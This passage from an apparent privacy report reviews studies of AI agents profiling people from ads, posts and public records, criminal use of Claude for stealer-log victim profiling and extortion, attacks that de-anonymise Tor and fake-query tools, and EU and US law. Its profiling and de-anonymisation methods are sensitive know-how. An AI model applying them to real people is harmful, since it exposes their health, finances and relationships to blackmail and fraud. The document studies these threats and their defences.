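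| Education | 45% | 27% | 22% |
| Employment | 62% | 47% | 57% |
| Preferred party | 40% | 20% | 3% |
| Income, in 12 bands | 9% | 8% | 9% |

The last column shows that the volunteers were not typical Australians. Guessing the most common national answer on party was right for only 3% of them, so doing better than that proves very little. Always guessing the more common sex among the volunteers would have been right about 64% of the time, which cuts the model's lead from 25 points to 11. The model clearly learned something about sex and age, though a little less than the paper's comparisons suggest, and almost nothing about exact income.

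The model was more accurate when it used a person's whole record instead of the adverts from one sitting. Its accuracy rose from 59% to 75% for sex and from 20% to 41% for age band.

In a smaller test, six people guessed the same traits from the adverts in 100 sittings. They were right about employment 38% of the time, compared with 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For sex, the figures were 74% and 75%. The tasks differed slightly, because the people saw pictures of the adverts while the models read descriptions. Chen and colleagues estimate that using the model costs 1/223 as much as human analysis.

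Facebook chooses adverts partly from what it has already inferred about a person, so the model may be recovering those inferences. A thief who lacks population data could therefore use a malicious browser extension to record the adverts and obtain some of what Facebook has inferred. But the experiment didn't include any search queries, and the browser history that an infostealer copies doesn't list the adverts people saw.

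### Profiling people from pseudonymous posts

*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system that reads everything a person has posted under a pseudonym. It uses four agents, each a language model with its own instructions. One plans the next step, one fetches posts, one looks for personal details, and one removes duplicates and contradictions. They work through ten posts at a time and keep a running list of findings, so the system can handle more than 1,500 comments from one person.

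The researchers divided the work this way because giving a model all the posts at once and asking for a profile worked poorly. A thief who pastes a long history into a chatbot may have the same problem.

The system used GPT-4 to profile 250 Reddit users, who had written an average of 857 posts and comments each. It found an average of 86 details per person, including jobs, relationships and health conditions. One user gave a clue to their height by doubting that they would fit into a Miata, a small sports car. Du and colleagues report that the system was more than 120 times as fast as human profilers and cost a fiftieth as much.

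Two of the researchers checked 1,000 of the details. The system had given 98% of these a confidence of 4 or 5 out of 5, and the researchers agreed with all of those. But they didn't know who the Reddit users were, so they could judge only whether the posts supported each detail, and would have accepted a false job if a user had lied about it.

Reddit posts also give more context than search queries. The posts averaged 42 words, and people wrote them for strangers who needed the background. A model can learn who is ill from "My wife has just been diagnosed with lupus" but not from "lupus symptoms". The 86 details per person are therefore a poor guide to what the same system would find in a search history.

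Some stolen search histories come without a name. Researchers from ETH Zurich and Anthropic have matched pseudonymous online profiles to real people for $1 to $4 each, using models that anyone can use, The Decoder reports. The models relied on clues such as professional details and interests, which search histories also contain. A thief might use the same method to identify the person behind a nameless history, but the researchers tested it on online profiles rather than search histories.

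### AI agents against professional investigators

*AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 1 December 2026) tested an agent that started from public information instead of one website. The agent had to answer intrusive questions about consenting volunteers' families, relationships and whereabouts, using only sources that anyone can query online. Some of these were paid lookup services, according to *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a detailed report on the experiments by the Chinese outlet 爱范儿.

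Three professional investigators and the agent researched the same seven volunteers and answered 88 questions fixed in advance. The investigators could use AI and their usual tools. After about four hours, they had an average score of 55% at an average cost of $284. The agent reached the same score for $16. When it continued, it reached 78% at an average cost of $70.

The agent also wrote dossiers on about 140 people, at roughly $100 each. The dossiers averaged 12,800 words and 12 photographs. Eighty-nine people read their own dossiers in full and rated them 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy on average. Four in five found at least one item that shocked them, and 27% thought the contents could seriously harm them or someone close to them. The typical reader estimated that the work would have taken a person 30 hours.

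The agent inferred some facts that the data did not state outright. It worked out one volunteer's home address from an email domain, kw23.ch, which stood for Kirchweg 23. By comparing dates, it found that another volunteer's two relationships had overlapped. The volunteer confirmed the affair and wrote that the finding "reveals infidelity I thought was well hidden."

Of the people who read their dossiers, 97% also found at least one mistake, and they judged that 13% of the false statements they assessed could cause significant harm. The agent listed one family's cat as a volunteer's sister because the cat had a Facebook account. It wrongly wrote that someone else had exaggerated their achievements, which the person said could end a career. A reader who has checked several true statements in a dossier is likely to believe the false ones too.

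Seven volunteers are a small sample, and the investigators were limited to online research, though in ordinary work they could also telephone or visit people. The 30-hour figure is the volunteers' own guess. Still, the cost difference is so large that a few points either way in the score would hardly change the conclusion that a detailed investigation of an ordinary person has become cheap.

The agent didn't have anyone's search history, so the study can't show how much one would add. Combining a search history with public records could be especially dangerous, because the history may contain a secret and the records can identify the spouse, employer and relatives whom a blackmailer could threaten to tell.

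Other personal files can add to a profile. In a Harvard-led study, 465 people let a language model examine the photos, calendars, contacts and location data on their phones. The model often made accurate, invasive inferences but was sometimes wrong, according to Bot Mutiny's *Harvard Study Reveals AI Smartphone Privacy Leakage* (2026). A thief with a laptop's files and browser history could combine them in much the same way.

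### Which stolen profiles criminals buy

Criminals' purchases are some of the best evidence of what they value. For *Know Your Cybercriminal* (2023), Campobasso and Allodi monitored an invitation-only Russian market for 161 days in the first half of 2021. The market sold bundles for impersonating particular internet users. Each contained stolen passwords and the details needed to make the buyer's browser look like the victim's, so that websites wouldn't ask for further proof of identity. An earlier study of the market, *Impersonation-as-a-Service* (2020), found more than 260,000 bundles for sale.

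The market removed a bundle from its listings once someone bought it, which let the researchers count sales. They followed 11,357 bundles, and 1,193 sold within a day. Bundles that sold cost $26 on average. The researchers estimated by extrapolation that the market offered almost 100,000 people's data in those months and took in between $540,000 and $715,000.

Buyers strongly preferred victims in rich countries. North Americans made up 12% of the bundles on offer but 35% of those sold, while Europeans made up 62% of the offers and 44% of the sales. The researchers estimated how much each feature mattered with a statistical model. Browsers and their cookies accounted for about 40% of what the model explained, the operating system for 17%, the wealth of the country for 9%, and the mix of stolen passwords for only 6%. The model explained just 28% of the variation in purchases, so buyers also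 had reasons it didn't capture.

The buyers had no way to choose victims by interest, so these results are only weak evidence that criminals don't care about people's interests. A listing showed the country, part of the IP address, the operating system, the number of cookies and the websites for which there were passwords, but not what the victim had searched for. The data also comes from 2021, before criminals could cheaply use a language model to summarise each victim.

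Buyers preferred rich countries, and they seem to have used a country's wealth as a rough sign of how much they could steal from one person. Searches in that person's history for private schools, tax on share sales or payday loans would be a much better sign.

### Evidence from real crimes

A threat report by Anthropic (2025) gives direct evidence that criminals have begun to profile people from infostealer logs. In one case, a criminal used MCP, a standard way to connect language models to other software, for "stealer log analysis and victim profiling". Forrester's *Vibe Hacking And No-Code Ransomware* lists the same use of Anthropic's Claude model among the report's fraud cases. Infostealer logs often contain browser histories, so this case is very close to the threat described here. One case doesn't establish that criminals classify search histories at scale, and no published study seems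 to have measured how often they do.

The infostealer Stealerium takes a screenshot and a webcam photograph when someone opens a page containing words such as "porn" or "sex", as Futurism and Ars Technica's *Sextortion with a twist* (2025) describe. The criminal can then threaten to publish both. Stealerium's code has been freely available since 2022, and the security company Proofpoint recently saw an increase in campaigns that used versions of it.

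Stealerium's detector is a classifier with a single topic, and it needs no language model. Crude word matching will make obvious mistakes. If it accepts parts of words, it could photograph someone reading about Essex, because the name contains "sex". But the criminal can change the word list, so the same feature could detect "bankruptcy" or the name of a clinic.

Earlier blackmail emails that claimed to have webcam footage were bluffs, according to heise online's *Malware secretly photographs users consuming porn*. The Stealerium malware can actually photograph users through their webcams while they watch porn. Proofpoint had not found any victims blackmailed with this feature, but that is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since victims have a strong reason to keep quiet.

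Criminals have also used AI for extortion on a larger scale. According to The Japan Times (2025), a hacker used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in 2025 to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and religious institutions, and demanded between $75,000 and $500,000. The stolen data included health and financial records. The case shows that AI can help with extortion over private information, but the targets were organisations and the records were not search histories.

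### Whether thieves care about interests

Most thieves probably want passwords and money and will never look at anyone's searches, because a thief who can log in to a victim's bank account doesn't need to know the victim's interests. The market data supports this. Buyers paid little, and they bought mainly fresh bundles that would get them into accounts.

The sceptic is probably right about most thefts so far. But a profile can also be a means of getting money, and whether it is worth making depends on its cost. Profiling a victim pays when:

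increase in the chance of success × money taken > cost of the profile

Suppose a successful fraud brings in $400. At the investigators' cost of $284 per person, a profile would have to raise the chance of success by 71 percentage points to cover its cost, which is unrealistic. At $16 it would have to raise the chance by four points, and at $2 by only half a point. A short prompt about a history the thief already has would cost less than $2. Paleka and colleagues similarly say that privacy in general has always depended on the expense of investigating an ordinary person.

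No experiment has measured how much a stolen search history raises a fraudster's chance of success, so the left side of the formula is unknown. The lower cost makes profiling plausible for many more victims, but doesn't prove that profiling is profitable.

Some people who steal a search history want the searches themselves, and even one query can be enough for them. A violent partner may want to know whether someone has looked for a refuge, and an employer in a dispute may want to know whether a worker has looked for a lawyer.

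Stolen searches also stay useful for longer than stolen passwords. On the Russian market, a bundle's chance of selling dropped sharply after a day and was negligible after six days, probably because buyers feared that the cookies and passwords would stop working. A victim can quickly change a password, but a blackmailer could still use their search for an abortion clinic or a divorce lawyer years later.

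## Hiding a search history from profiling

People can hide who is searching, mix fake searches with real ones, keep the profile on their own device, encrypt the query so the search engine can't read it, or delete their history afterwards. Researchers have attacked several of these defences in the role of a search engine that already has some of a person's earlier searches. This is realistic because most people have made thousands of unprotected searches before they start hiding them.

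### Hiding who is searching

A proxy is a server that forwards a person's searches, so the search engine sees the proxy's IP address instead of theirs. But the proxy's operator can record the searches, so the person has to trust the operator instead of the search engine. Tor reduces this problem by passing traffic through several computers in turn, so no single computer can link a person to what they searched for.

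Tor can't help people who stay signed in, as nearly half of the Google users at Castelluccia and colleagues' exit node did.

People who sign out can still be identified by the words in their searches. Peddinti and Saxena (2011), in *On the effectiveness of Anonymizing Networks for Web Search Privacy*, chose 60 people from the AOL file. They treated each person's first two months of searches as the history a search engine had collected before the person switched to Tor. They mixed the third month's searches with those of other AOL users and trained a classifier to pick out the person's own. The classifier used only the words and length of each query.

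It found 26% of a person's queries on average when the pool contained 99 other people, and 19% when it contained 999. For a few people it found between 80% and 98%, even in the larger pool.

In one example, a person had made 192 of about 46,000 queries in the pool. The classifier flagged 61 queries, and 45 of them were that person's, a precision of 74% and a recall of 23%. A query picked at random would have been theirs 0.4% of the time. (Elsewhere the paper puts the same person's recall above 58%, so the example may come from a different run.)

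The classifier probably relied mostly on unusual words. It correctly attributed "j c penney catalog" to one person in a pool of 100, but failed to do so in a pool of 300, where more people had searched for the same shop.

*SimAttack* (2016) describes a faster attack that compares queries by the words they share:

similarity = 2 × words in common / (words in first query + words in second query)

The similarity between "flights lisbon" and "cheap flights lisbon" is 2 × 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.8. The attack compares each new query with each person's past queries, gives the closest matches the most weight, and attributes the query to the person with the highest score. With 1,000 people, it took 27 minutes on a desktop computer, while a method like Peddinti and Saxena's took five days.

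Among 100 very active AOL users, the attack attributed 36.7% of queries to the right person (its recall), with a precision of 42.9%. Among 15,000 users, recall fell to 11.9% and precision to 17.7%. People who search less would be harder to recognise. Recall also fell from 36.7% to 16.9% when the attacker had only a twentieth of each person's earlier searches.

About three-quarters of the queries the attack missed contained no word the person had used before. Tor therefore works best for the first search on a new subject, such as a newly diagnosed illness. It does not protect a query that contains the person's name.

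Neither experiment sent searches through Tor. Both assumed that Tor hid everything except the text of the searches, so a real search engine might also find clues in their timing or in the browser's settings.

In 2011 the developers of TrackMeNot, a tool that makes fake searches, wrote that using Tor for privacy raised the time for a search from half a second to about ten seconds. Search engines also often asked Tor users to prove that they weren't bots.

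*X-Search* (2018) proposes a proxy that runs inside SGX, a protected area of some Intel processors meant to stop even the computer's owner from reading the data inside. Users then have to trust Intel's hardware instead of the proxy's operator.

### How the tools make fake searches

Query obfuscation sends the search engine fake queries along with the real ones, without hiding who is searching. The best-known tool, TrackMeNot, is a browser extension that came out in 2006, after the AOL release.

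The TrackMeNot extension starts with a list of phrases from news feeds and popular searches. It sends one of them as a query, sometimes shortened to its longest word. It then replaces another entry on the list with a word or phrase from the results page, so each user's list gradually becomes different. It can send related queries in quick bursts, as people do, and it follows some search results but avoids adverts.

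GooPIR hides each real query inside a longer one. For every word the person types, it picks other words that are about equally common, and uses them to build fake queries of the same length. It then joins the real and fake queries with "OR". Someone who searches for "lupus symptoms" might send "lupus symptoms OR harbour tariffs OR violin drought OR senate gravel". GooPIR removes the irrelevant results on the person's computer.

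Both tools leave the real query readable, including any name or phone number in it. Fake queries can also create false suspicion. Security expert Bruce Schneier warned that TrackMeNot might send searches about HIV, drugs or bombs. Its developers replied that users could avoid this by choosing suitable news feeds.

In *TrackMeNot*, developers Toubiana, Subramanian and Nissenbaum (2011) also tested whether fake queries could change a real company's profiles of its users. They used eight new Yahoo accounts because Yahoo showed people the interests it had inferred from their activity. They assigned each account two random topics and sent about 180 fake queries from it.

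On average, 44% of the categories belonging to the chosen topics appeared in Yahoo's list of interests. But only 20% of the interests listed were related to those topics. Queries meant to suggest an interest in government and the military, for example, contained many country names, which Yahoo mostly treated as signs of an interest in travel.

The experiment shows that fake queries can add interests to a profile. The accounts had no real searches to hide, so it doesn't show the paper's conclusion that fake queries can hide real interests. The test also used a special query generator and sent three queries a minute, while TrackMeNot's default was three an hour to each search engine.

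### Telling fake searches from real ones

Before the Yahoo experiment, *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation* (Peddinti and Saxena, 2010) tested whether a search engine could filter out TrackMeNot's fake searches. Peddinti and Saxena replayed one month of searches by 60 AOL users while TrackMeNot ran. They trained classifiers on each person's previous two months of searches and on 42,334 fake searches from a separate copy of TrackMeNot.

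The classifiers identified 48.9% of the real queries on average and, according to the paper, mistook only 0.02% of the fakes for real ones. The paper's results for individual groups imply a false-positive rate closer to 0.08%. If a person made 100 real searches and TrackMeNot sent 10,000 fake ones, the search engine would identify about 49 of the real searches and mistake between two and eight fakes for real ones. Between 86% and 96% of the searches it classified as real would be real.

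The 48.9% is probably too high for any one classifier, because it averages the best results from three. To match it, a search engine would have to know in advance which classifier would work best. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that the paper reports separately, found only about 21%. Results also ranged from under 10% to 100% between people.

Toubiana and colleagues replied that the attack wrongly discarded half of people's real searches. They also pointed out that the test had used the default news feeds and never restarted the browser, which kept TrackMeNot from refreshing its list. They had since added more feeds.

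Losing half of the real searches may matter little to a profiler. In the Samsung phone-log tests, most models' scores barely fell when the researchers deleted a random half of the entries. The half that remains after TrackMeNot's filter isn't random, though, because it consists mainly of searches that resemble earlier ones. A search engine would therefore keep a good record of someone's lasting interests but miss more of the new ones.

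The classifiers needed the user's own search history. When Peddinti and Saxena used a stranger's history instead, the classifiers identified none of the user's real queries. Someone who uses TrackMeNot from their first search on a new account would therefore be much harder to profile than someone who installs it after years of searching without it.

*SimAttack* tested the same defences on 100 of AOL's most active users, with TrackMeNot sending 60 fake queries an hour for eight hours a day. In the table, "hidden identity" means the search engine can't see who sent a query, as with Tor. For GooPIR used alone, precision is the share of the attack's guesses that were right.

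| Defence | Real queries recovered (recall) | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden identity | 36.7% | 42.9% |
| TrackMeNot, with news feeds the attacker doesn't know | 36.8% | 62.4% |
| TrackMeNot, with news feeds the attacker knows | 45.3% | 87.1% |
| GooPIR with one fake | 60.2% | 88% |
| GooPIR with seven fakes | 50.6% | 63% |
| Hidden identity and TrackMeNot, feeds unknown | 20.5% | 40.7% |
| Hidden identity and TrackMeNot, feeds known | 35.4% | 14.7% |
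| Hidden identity and GooPIR with seven fakes | 27.6% | Not reported |

GooPIR's designers expected an attacker to do no better than guess which query was real. With seven fake queries for each real one, a guess would be right one time in eight, but the attack found the real query about half the time. GooPIR picks each word in a fake query separately, so the fakes rarely resemble the person's past searches.

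Sending more TrackMeNot queries didn't lower recall, because the attack classifies each query separately. It did lower precision, since more fakes gave the attacker more chances to mistake a fake for a real query. When TrackMeNot sent only one fake an hour, almost everything the attack labelled as real was real.

Combining fake queries with a hidden identity protected people better than either did alone, but the attack still recovered at least a fifth of their queries.

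The attack may have had an unfair advantage against TrackMeNot, because the real searches came from 2006 and the fake ones from 2014 news headlines. The researchers found that 86% of the words in the fakes also appeared in the AOL file. But a word counted even if it appeared only once among some 20 million queries, so the fakes could still have been about noticeably different subjects.

A broader review, *OB-PWS*, analysed six systems that send fake queries and found weaknesses in their designs.

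### What fake searches can't hide

Better fake queries would fix some of these faults, but Houssiau, Liénart and colleagues (2023) proved in *Web Privacy* that there is a limit to what fakes can achieve. They consider a tool that sends each real query in a block with several fakes, to an attacker who knows the person's usual searches and how the tool works. The tool has to hide both which query is real and which topic interests the person, and it has to keep the real query hidden even if the attacker later learns the topic.

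These aims conflict. Suppose a tool sends blocks of 12 equally believable queries, divided evenly among a number of topics.

| Topics in the block | Queries per topic | Chance of guessing the topic | Chance of finding the query once the topic is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 100% | 8% |
| 3 | 4 | 33% | 25% |
| 12 | 1 | 8% | 100% |

If someone searches for "hiking in Sardinia" and the tool adds 11 other searches about hiking there, the search engine learns where they are going. If the other 11 are about unrelated topics, anyone who finds out about the trip can tell which search was real. The only way to reduce both risks is to send larger blocks of searches, which slows down searching and puts more load on the search engine.

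Houssiau and colleagues tested one design on real searches and found that its protection fell well short of even the theoretical limit. They made the strong assumption that the attacker knows the person's habits, but a search engine with years of that person's history comes close to knowing them. Their model also leaves out information that could help an attacker, because it considers one query at a time and ignores clicks.

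Searches made over several days are harder to imitate. Someone worried about a knee may search for "knee pain", then "meniscus tear" and then "meniscus surgery recovery time". If each search is sent with unrelated fakes, only the knee searches form a sensible sequence. *Intent-aware Query Obfuscation for Privacy Protection in Personalized Web Search* (Ahmad, Chang and Wang, 2018) describes a tool that invents whole sequences of fake searches. It finds the person's topic in the Open Directory Project's tree of categories and picks other topics that are about as specific. When the person moves to a narrower topic, the tool does the same in its fake searches, for example by going from "road bikes" to "carbon road bike forks". It also clicks on results.

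Ahmad and colleagues report that this worked better than earlier tools on AOL data, though by measures they designed themselves. They acknowledge that it doesn't protect people who search for their own names.

Fake searches also have to withstand future attacks, because a search engine can keep a log for years and filter out the fakes later with a better model. Researchers have broken TrackMeNot's early protection by looking at meaning, vocabulary and capital letters, and Houssiau and colleagues point out that such attacks also expose searches people made in the past.

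TrackMeNot's developers call it an imperfect remedy that lets people resist data collection in the meantime. Houssiau and colleagues object that people install such tools for protection and may search more freely because of them. The objection is strong, since someone who trusts TrackMeNot too much could reveal more than someone who doesn't use it.

### Denying an interest

A weaker aim is to make any particular search deniable. Toubiana and colleagues argue that if enough people used TrackMeNot, anyone could claim that an embarrassing query was fake, including people who had never installed it. If an observer can't tell real queries from fakes, the chance that a given query is fake is:

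chance = share of people using the tool × share of their queries that are fake

If 10% of people use a tool that sends fake queries, and half of their queries are fake, a randomly chosen person's search has a 5% chance of being fake. Someone accused of making a search would therefore have a weak defense in saying that the tool sent it. The defense would be stronger if every browser sent fake queries by default, but only while nobody could filter them out.

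Deniability also depends on who is using the profile. A court may care about a 5% chance of being wrong, but a blackmailer like the one who sent 555 threats in the earlier example would not.

*It wasn't me! Plausible Deniability in Web Search* (Mac Aonghusa and Leith, 2016) used Google's adverts to test whether people could deny an interest in a sensitive topic. The researchers' software repeatedly sent the same neutral "probe" query among searches about health, money or sexual orientation. If the adverts next to the probe changed in a way that matched the topic, Google had probably picked up the interest. The method detected this 98% of the time, with an average false-positive rate below 1%.

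They scored the risk for each topic as follows:

score = probability of an interest after the searches / probability before them

A score near 1 means the searches have revealed almost nothing. If the probability rises from 2% to 60%, the score is 30. For every topic tested, three to five revealing queries were enough to raise the probability of an interest above 50%.

Random fake queries and misleading clicks gave little or no protection for anything more than isolated queries. Bayes' rule helps to explain why. Suppose 1% of people are worried about debt, and each of three queries is five times as common among them as among everyone else. If the queries are independent within each group, the odds that someone who makes all three is worried about debt rise from 1:99 to 125:99, a probability of 56%. Adding a random query about violins, which is equally common in both groups, leaves those odds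 unchanged.

Searching for a "proxy topic", one that interests advertisers but that the person doesn't mind revealing, worked better. Someone worried about bankruptcy, for example, might repeatedly search for garden furniture. These searches protected deniability for all the sensitive topics tested.

The result may not extend beyond adverts. The researchers' model makes the probabilities of all topics add up to 100%, so strong evidence for garden furniture lowers the probability of bankruptcy, even though a person can be interested in both. An advertising system may use its few spaces for garden furniture adverts, but the debt searches remain in the log, where a lender or a thief looking for any sign of debt would still find them.

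### Fake searches and language models

Language models could make fake searches more believable, because they can write a sequence of searches for an invented person with an invented problem. They could also help a search engine detect the fake searches. Recent experiments provide little evidence about whether users or search engines would gain more.

*Distortion Search, A Web Search Privacy Heuristic* (2025) tested whether four standard classifiers could tell 122 of its fake queries from 248 real ones from AOL. Their accuracy ranged from 52% to 78%, which the paper presents as a sign that the fakes were hard to detect. But two-thirds of the queries were real, so a program that always answered "real" would have scored 67%. The test also included no current language models.

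*PromptPET* (2026) applies obfuscation to people's requests to AI agents. It scores each private detail by how much the answer depends on it, so that it can freely change the details that matter little. If a detail is essential, the tool can keep it and add other plausible details beside it. For example, someone who asks for a meal plan because they have diabetes might appear to be asking about several conditions.

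Hiding a real condition among false ones could fail over a longer history. Suppose every message mentions the real condition and three false ones, chosen at random each time from a list of 49. The first two messages will both mention the real condition, but on average they will share only 0.18 false ones. To keep the real condition hidden, the tool would have to repeat the same false ones for months and keep them consistent with everything else the person says.

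A tool on a person's device can read their entire search history and write fake searches in the same style. These might defeat an attack like SimAttack, which relies on words familiar from the person's past searches, but still fail against a search engine that checks them against other data. For example, the search engine may have a phone's location at a clinic, which no text generator can fake.

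### Keeping the profile on the device

People can get personalised results without giving the search engine a profile. Ahmad and colleagues designed a tool that sends the search engine a mixture of real and fake queries. It keeps an accurate profile on the person's computer and uses it to reorder the results to suit their interests, much as Teevan and colleagues' software did in 2005.

Chrome's Topics system tested a related idea for advertising on a large scale. Each week, Chrome picked a person's five main topics from the websites they had visited. A participating website could receive up to three topics, one for each of the previous three weeks. About 5% of the time, Chrome gave it a random topic instead.

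The random topics offered little deniability for common interests. With 469 topics, the chance that Chrome showed a particular one at random was 0.05/469, or about 0.01%. If Chrome showed a website that topic for 1% of people because of their real browsing, about 99% of the people for whom the website saw it had it in their profile.

Two websites could also identify shared visitors by comparing the topics they had collected over several weeks. In 2023, Jha, Trevisan and colleagues estimated from real browsing data that this could correctly match a person in a pool of 1,000 up to 15% to 17% of the time. Topics didn't prevent tracking, but made it harder than with a cookie shared between websites, which identifies a browser immediately.

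In October 2025 Google announced that it would retire Topics, citing low use. The system limited what advertisers learned from people's browsing. Even if it had succeeded, it would have done little to hide searches from Google, because Google Search still received every query.

Infostealer malware could also copy a profile stored on the device, along with the browsing history. A thief might find the profile more convenient than the raw list because it summarizes the history.

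### Searching without revealing the query

Cryptography can let a search engine answer a query it can't read. For a long time this was too slow to use. In 2010 and 2011, Peddinti and Saxena dismissed such methods as impractical because they needed too much computing and data transfer, and *SimAttack* raised a similar objection in 2016.

Tiptoe, a search engine that Alexandra Henzinger and colleagues described in 2023, came much closer to being practical. It stores an embedding of every page. The person's device turns the query into an embedding, encrypts it and sends it to the server. Homomorphic encryption lets the server multiply the encrypted numbers by those in each page's embedding and add up the results without decrypting them. The server returns encrypted scores that only the person's device can read.

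The server has to do this for every page in its index. If it skipped the pages about gardening, that would reveal that the query wasn't about gardening. Tiptoe searched 360 million pages in 2.7 seconds, using 145 core-seconds of computing (the work one processor core does in 145 seconds) and transferring about 57 megabytes. Most of that transfer could happen before the person typed anything.

Assuming one core costs 5 cents an hour, the computing costs about 0.2 cents per query. That is cheap for one person, but a billion searches a day would cost about $2 million a day.

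Tiptoe's results were also worse. On a standard test, it placed the best page at position 7.7 on average, compared with 2.3 for a strong search system without encryption. A search engine that can't read queries also can't use clicks to learn what people meant, or sell adverts that match their searches. Companies that depend on search advertising therefore have little reason to adopt the method.

This kind of encryption protects only the query. If the person opens a page about lupus from the results, the website's operator can see the visit, and the browser may record the page in the history that an infostealer copies.

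### Deleting, pausing and removing extensions

Deleting a search history works best before anyone has copied it. Someone who searches 20 times a day makes 36,500 searches in five years. If they set their Google Account to delete searches after three months, a thief who later gets into the account will find about 1,800 of them, or 5%. But a thief who got in the day before the user changed the setting could have already copied the full history.

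| Action | Effect on the search engine | Effect on a thief |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the account's search history | Removes those searches from the account, though some other records remain | Leaves less to find in the account, but doesn't affect the browser's list |
| Clearing the browser's history | Leaves the search engine's copy in place | Leaves fewer pages for an infostealer to copy |
| Turning off the account's history | Stops new searches from being saved to the account, but not temporary use of recent ones | Stops the account's history from growing |
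| Searching in a private window | Hides nothing that the person types | Keeps those searches out of the browser's list |
| Removing a spying extension | Changes nothing the search engine already has | Stops further collection by that extension |

Deleting searches may not delete what a company has learned from them. As with the decayed sums described earlier, software can keep updating topic weights after the original queries are gone. People can check for a remaining profile by using Majumder and Shrivastava's method before and after the deletion. If the same topics appear both times, the company may still be using a profile, though location and account settings could also explain the result.

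If someone pauses their search history only while they look for a divorce lawyer, the gap may reveal when something was happening. An empty browser history can also alarm a controlling partner who regularly checks it. In that situation, using a device the partner can't reach is safer than deleting the history.

Fake queries do little against an infostealer. If TrackMeNot sends them through a hidden page that the browser leaves out of its history, the stolen browser history contains only the real searches. A thief who also got into the user's search account could compare its history with the browser's and remove most of the fake queries without a classifier.

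Someone whose laptop is infected should first remove the malware or switch to another device, because changing passwords on the infected laptop may give the thief the new ones. They should then sign out of all sessions, which makes stolen cookies useless, and change their passwords. Removing a malicious extension ends its access, but none of these steps deletes searches that have already reached someone else's server.

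## What the law allows companies and police to do

Companies in the European Union may profile people, but they need a special justification to process data about health, religion, politics or sexuality. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so federal regulators mostly act when a company has deceived people or treated them unfairly. American police can get a warrant that requires Google to search everyone's queries for a phrase, and judges disagree about when this is legal.

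### Profiling under EU law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person. Its examples include predicting someone's health, economic situation, interests or movements. Sorting a person's search queries by topic to find their interests would count as profiling, and so would using the queries to estimate whether they are in debt.

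Profiling is legal if the company has a valid ground for it, such as the person's consent or a legitimate interest that the person's rights don't outweigh. Anyone can object to profiling for direct marketing, and the company must then stop.

Article 9 of the GDPR sets a stricter rule for "special categories" of data, which a company may not process unless an exception applies. These categories cover racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data that identifies someone, health, and sex life or sexual orientation. For advertising, the most relevant exception is the person's explicit consent.

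Debt and unemployment are not on the list, so a company that inferred money trouble from the ten-query history in the earlier examples would face only the GDPR's ordinary rules. One of those rules restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, which involved a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself such a decision if lenders rely heavily on the score.

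### When an inference counts as sensitive data

Three rulings by the Court of Justice indicate how EU law might treat queries that only hint at a sensitive trait.

The first ruling, in 2022, was about a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that put declarations of interests online, including the names of people's partners. The court held that a partner's name can indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation, so Article 9 applied.

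In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the court considered Facebook's collection of data about its users' visits to other websites and apps. It held that Article 9 can apply to a visit to a dating or health site, for example, if the data reveals a sensitive trait, even if the information is wrong or the company wasn't looking for it. If a company collects sensitive and harmless data together and can't separate them, Article 9 covers the whole set even if only one item is sensitive.

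The 2024 *Lindenapotheke* ruling involved a German pharmacist who sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon. The court treated the customers' orders as health data because the medicines were probably for the customers themselves, even though some may have been buying for other people.

The reasoning in these cases fits search histories well, although none of the cases was about search queries and searching for a medicine is weaker evidence of illness than ordering it. A search, like an order, may be made for someone else, and a history of several years will almost certainly contain at least one sensitive query.

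The court has not said how probable an inference must be for the underlying data to count as sensitive. If every statistical association counted, such as the one Bi and colleagues found between computer science and Jewish users, nearly all search histories and most shopping records would be sensitive data. The court has also ruled out limiting Article 9 to companies that set out to infer sensitive traits. The broad rule does help people whom a model labels wrongly, because a false label about their health gets the same protection as a true one.

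### The Avast case

Avast sold antivirus software and browser extensions that it advertised as protection against online tracking. In February 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the company of using these products to collect people's browsing data and of selling it through a subsidiary, Jumpshot, to more than 100 companies between 2014 and 2020.

The data included searches and visited pages, with exact times, a rough location and an identifier for each browser. In a small sample, the FTC found a visit to a paper on breast cancer symptoms, a search for government jobs paying over $100,000, directions from Google Maps, and a dating site link containing a member's ID. Avast had told users that it would share their data only in anonymous, combined form. But according to the FTC, some of Jumpshot's products let buyers follow individual browsers over time, and some buyers could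 match the records with other data about the same people.

Avast agreed to pay $16.5 million. The FTC's order also banned it from selling browsing data from Avast products for advertising, and required it to get express consent before selling browsing data from its other products. Avast had to delete the data it had given Jumpshot, along with any models or algorithms made from it, and tell affected users about the case. The order could not retrieve the copies that buyers already had. The Czech data protection authority separately fined Avast 351 million koruna, about €14 million, under the GDPR.

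The FTC's case relied heavily on what Avast had failed to tell people and on its false promise of anonymity. A company that openly discloses that it sells user data, as the extensions in LayerX's survey did, would be harder to challenge on those grounds. Some states go further, including Washington, whose My Health My Data Act of 2023 requires consent for many uses of health data and defines that data to include health information that an algorithm infers from other data.

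### Search histories as training data

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board advised that EU law lets a company train AI on personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest, the training is necessary for that interest, and people's rights don't outweigh it. But a legitimate interest alone isn't enough for the sensitive data covered by Article 9. Google's legal position in Europe may therefore depend on how well its filters remove sensitive information from saved searches before training.

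In the United States, a class-action law firm announced an investigation into Google's training policy in August, but this is weak evidence that the policy broke the law, because the firm may be looking for clients. The Avast order covered the algorithms as well as the data, which shows how far a regulator can go when a company has obtained data improperly.

### How a keyword warrant works

Police usually identify a suspect and then ask a judge for a warrant to search that person's belongings. With a reverse keyword warrant, they start with a search term, such as the address of a burgled house, and ask who typed it.

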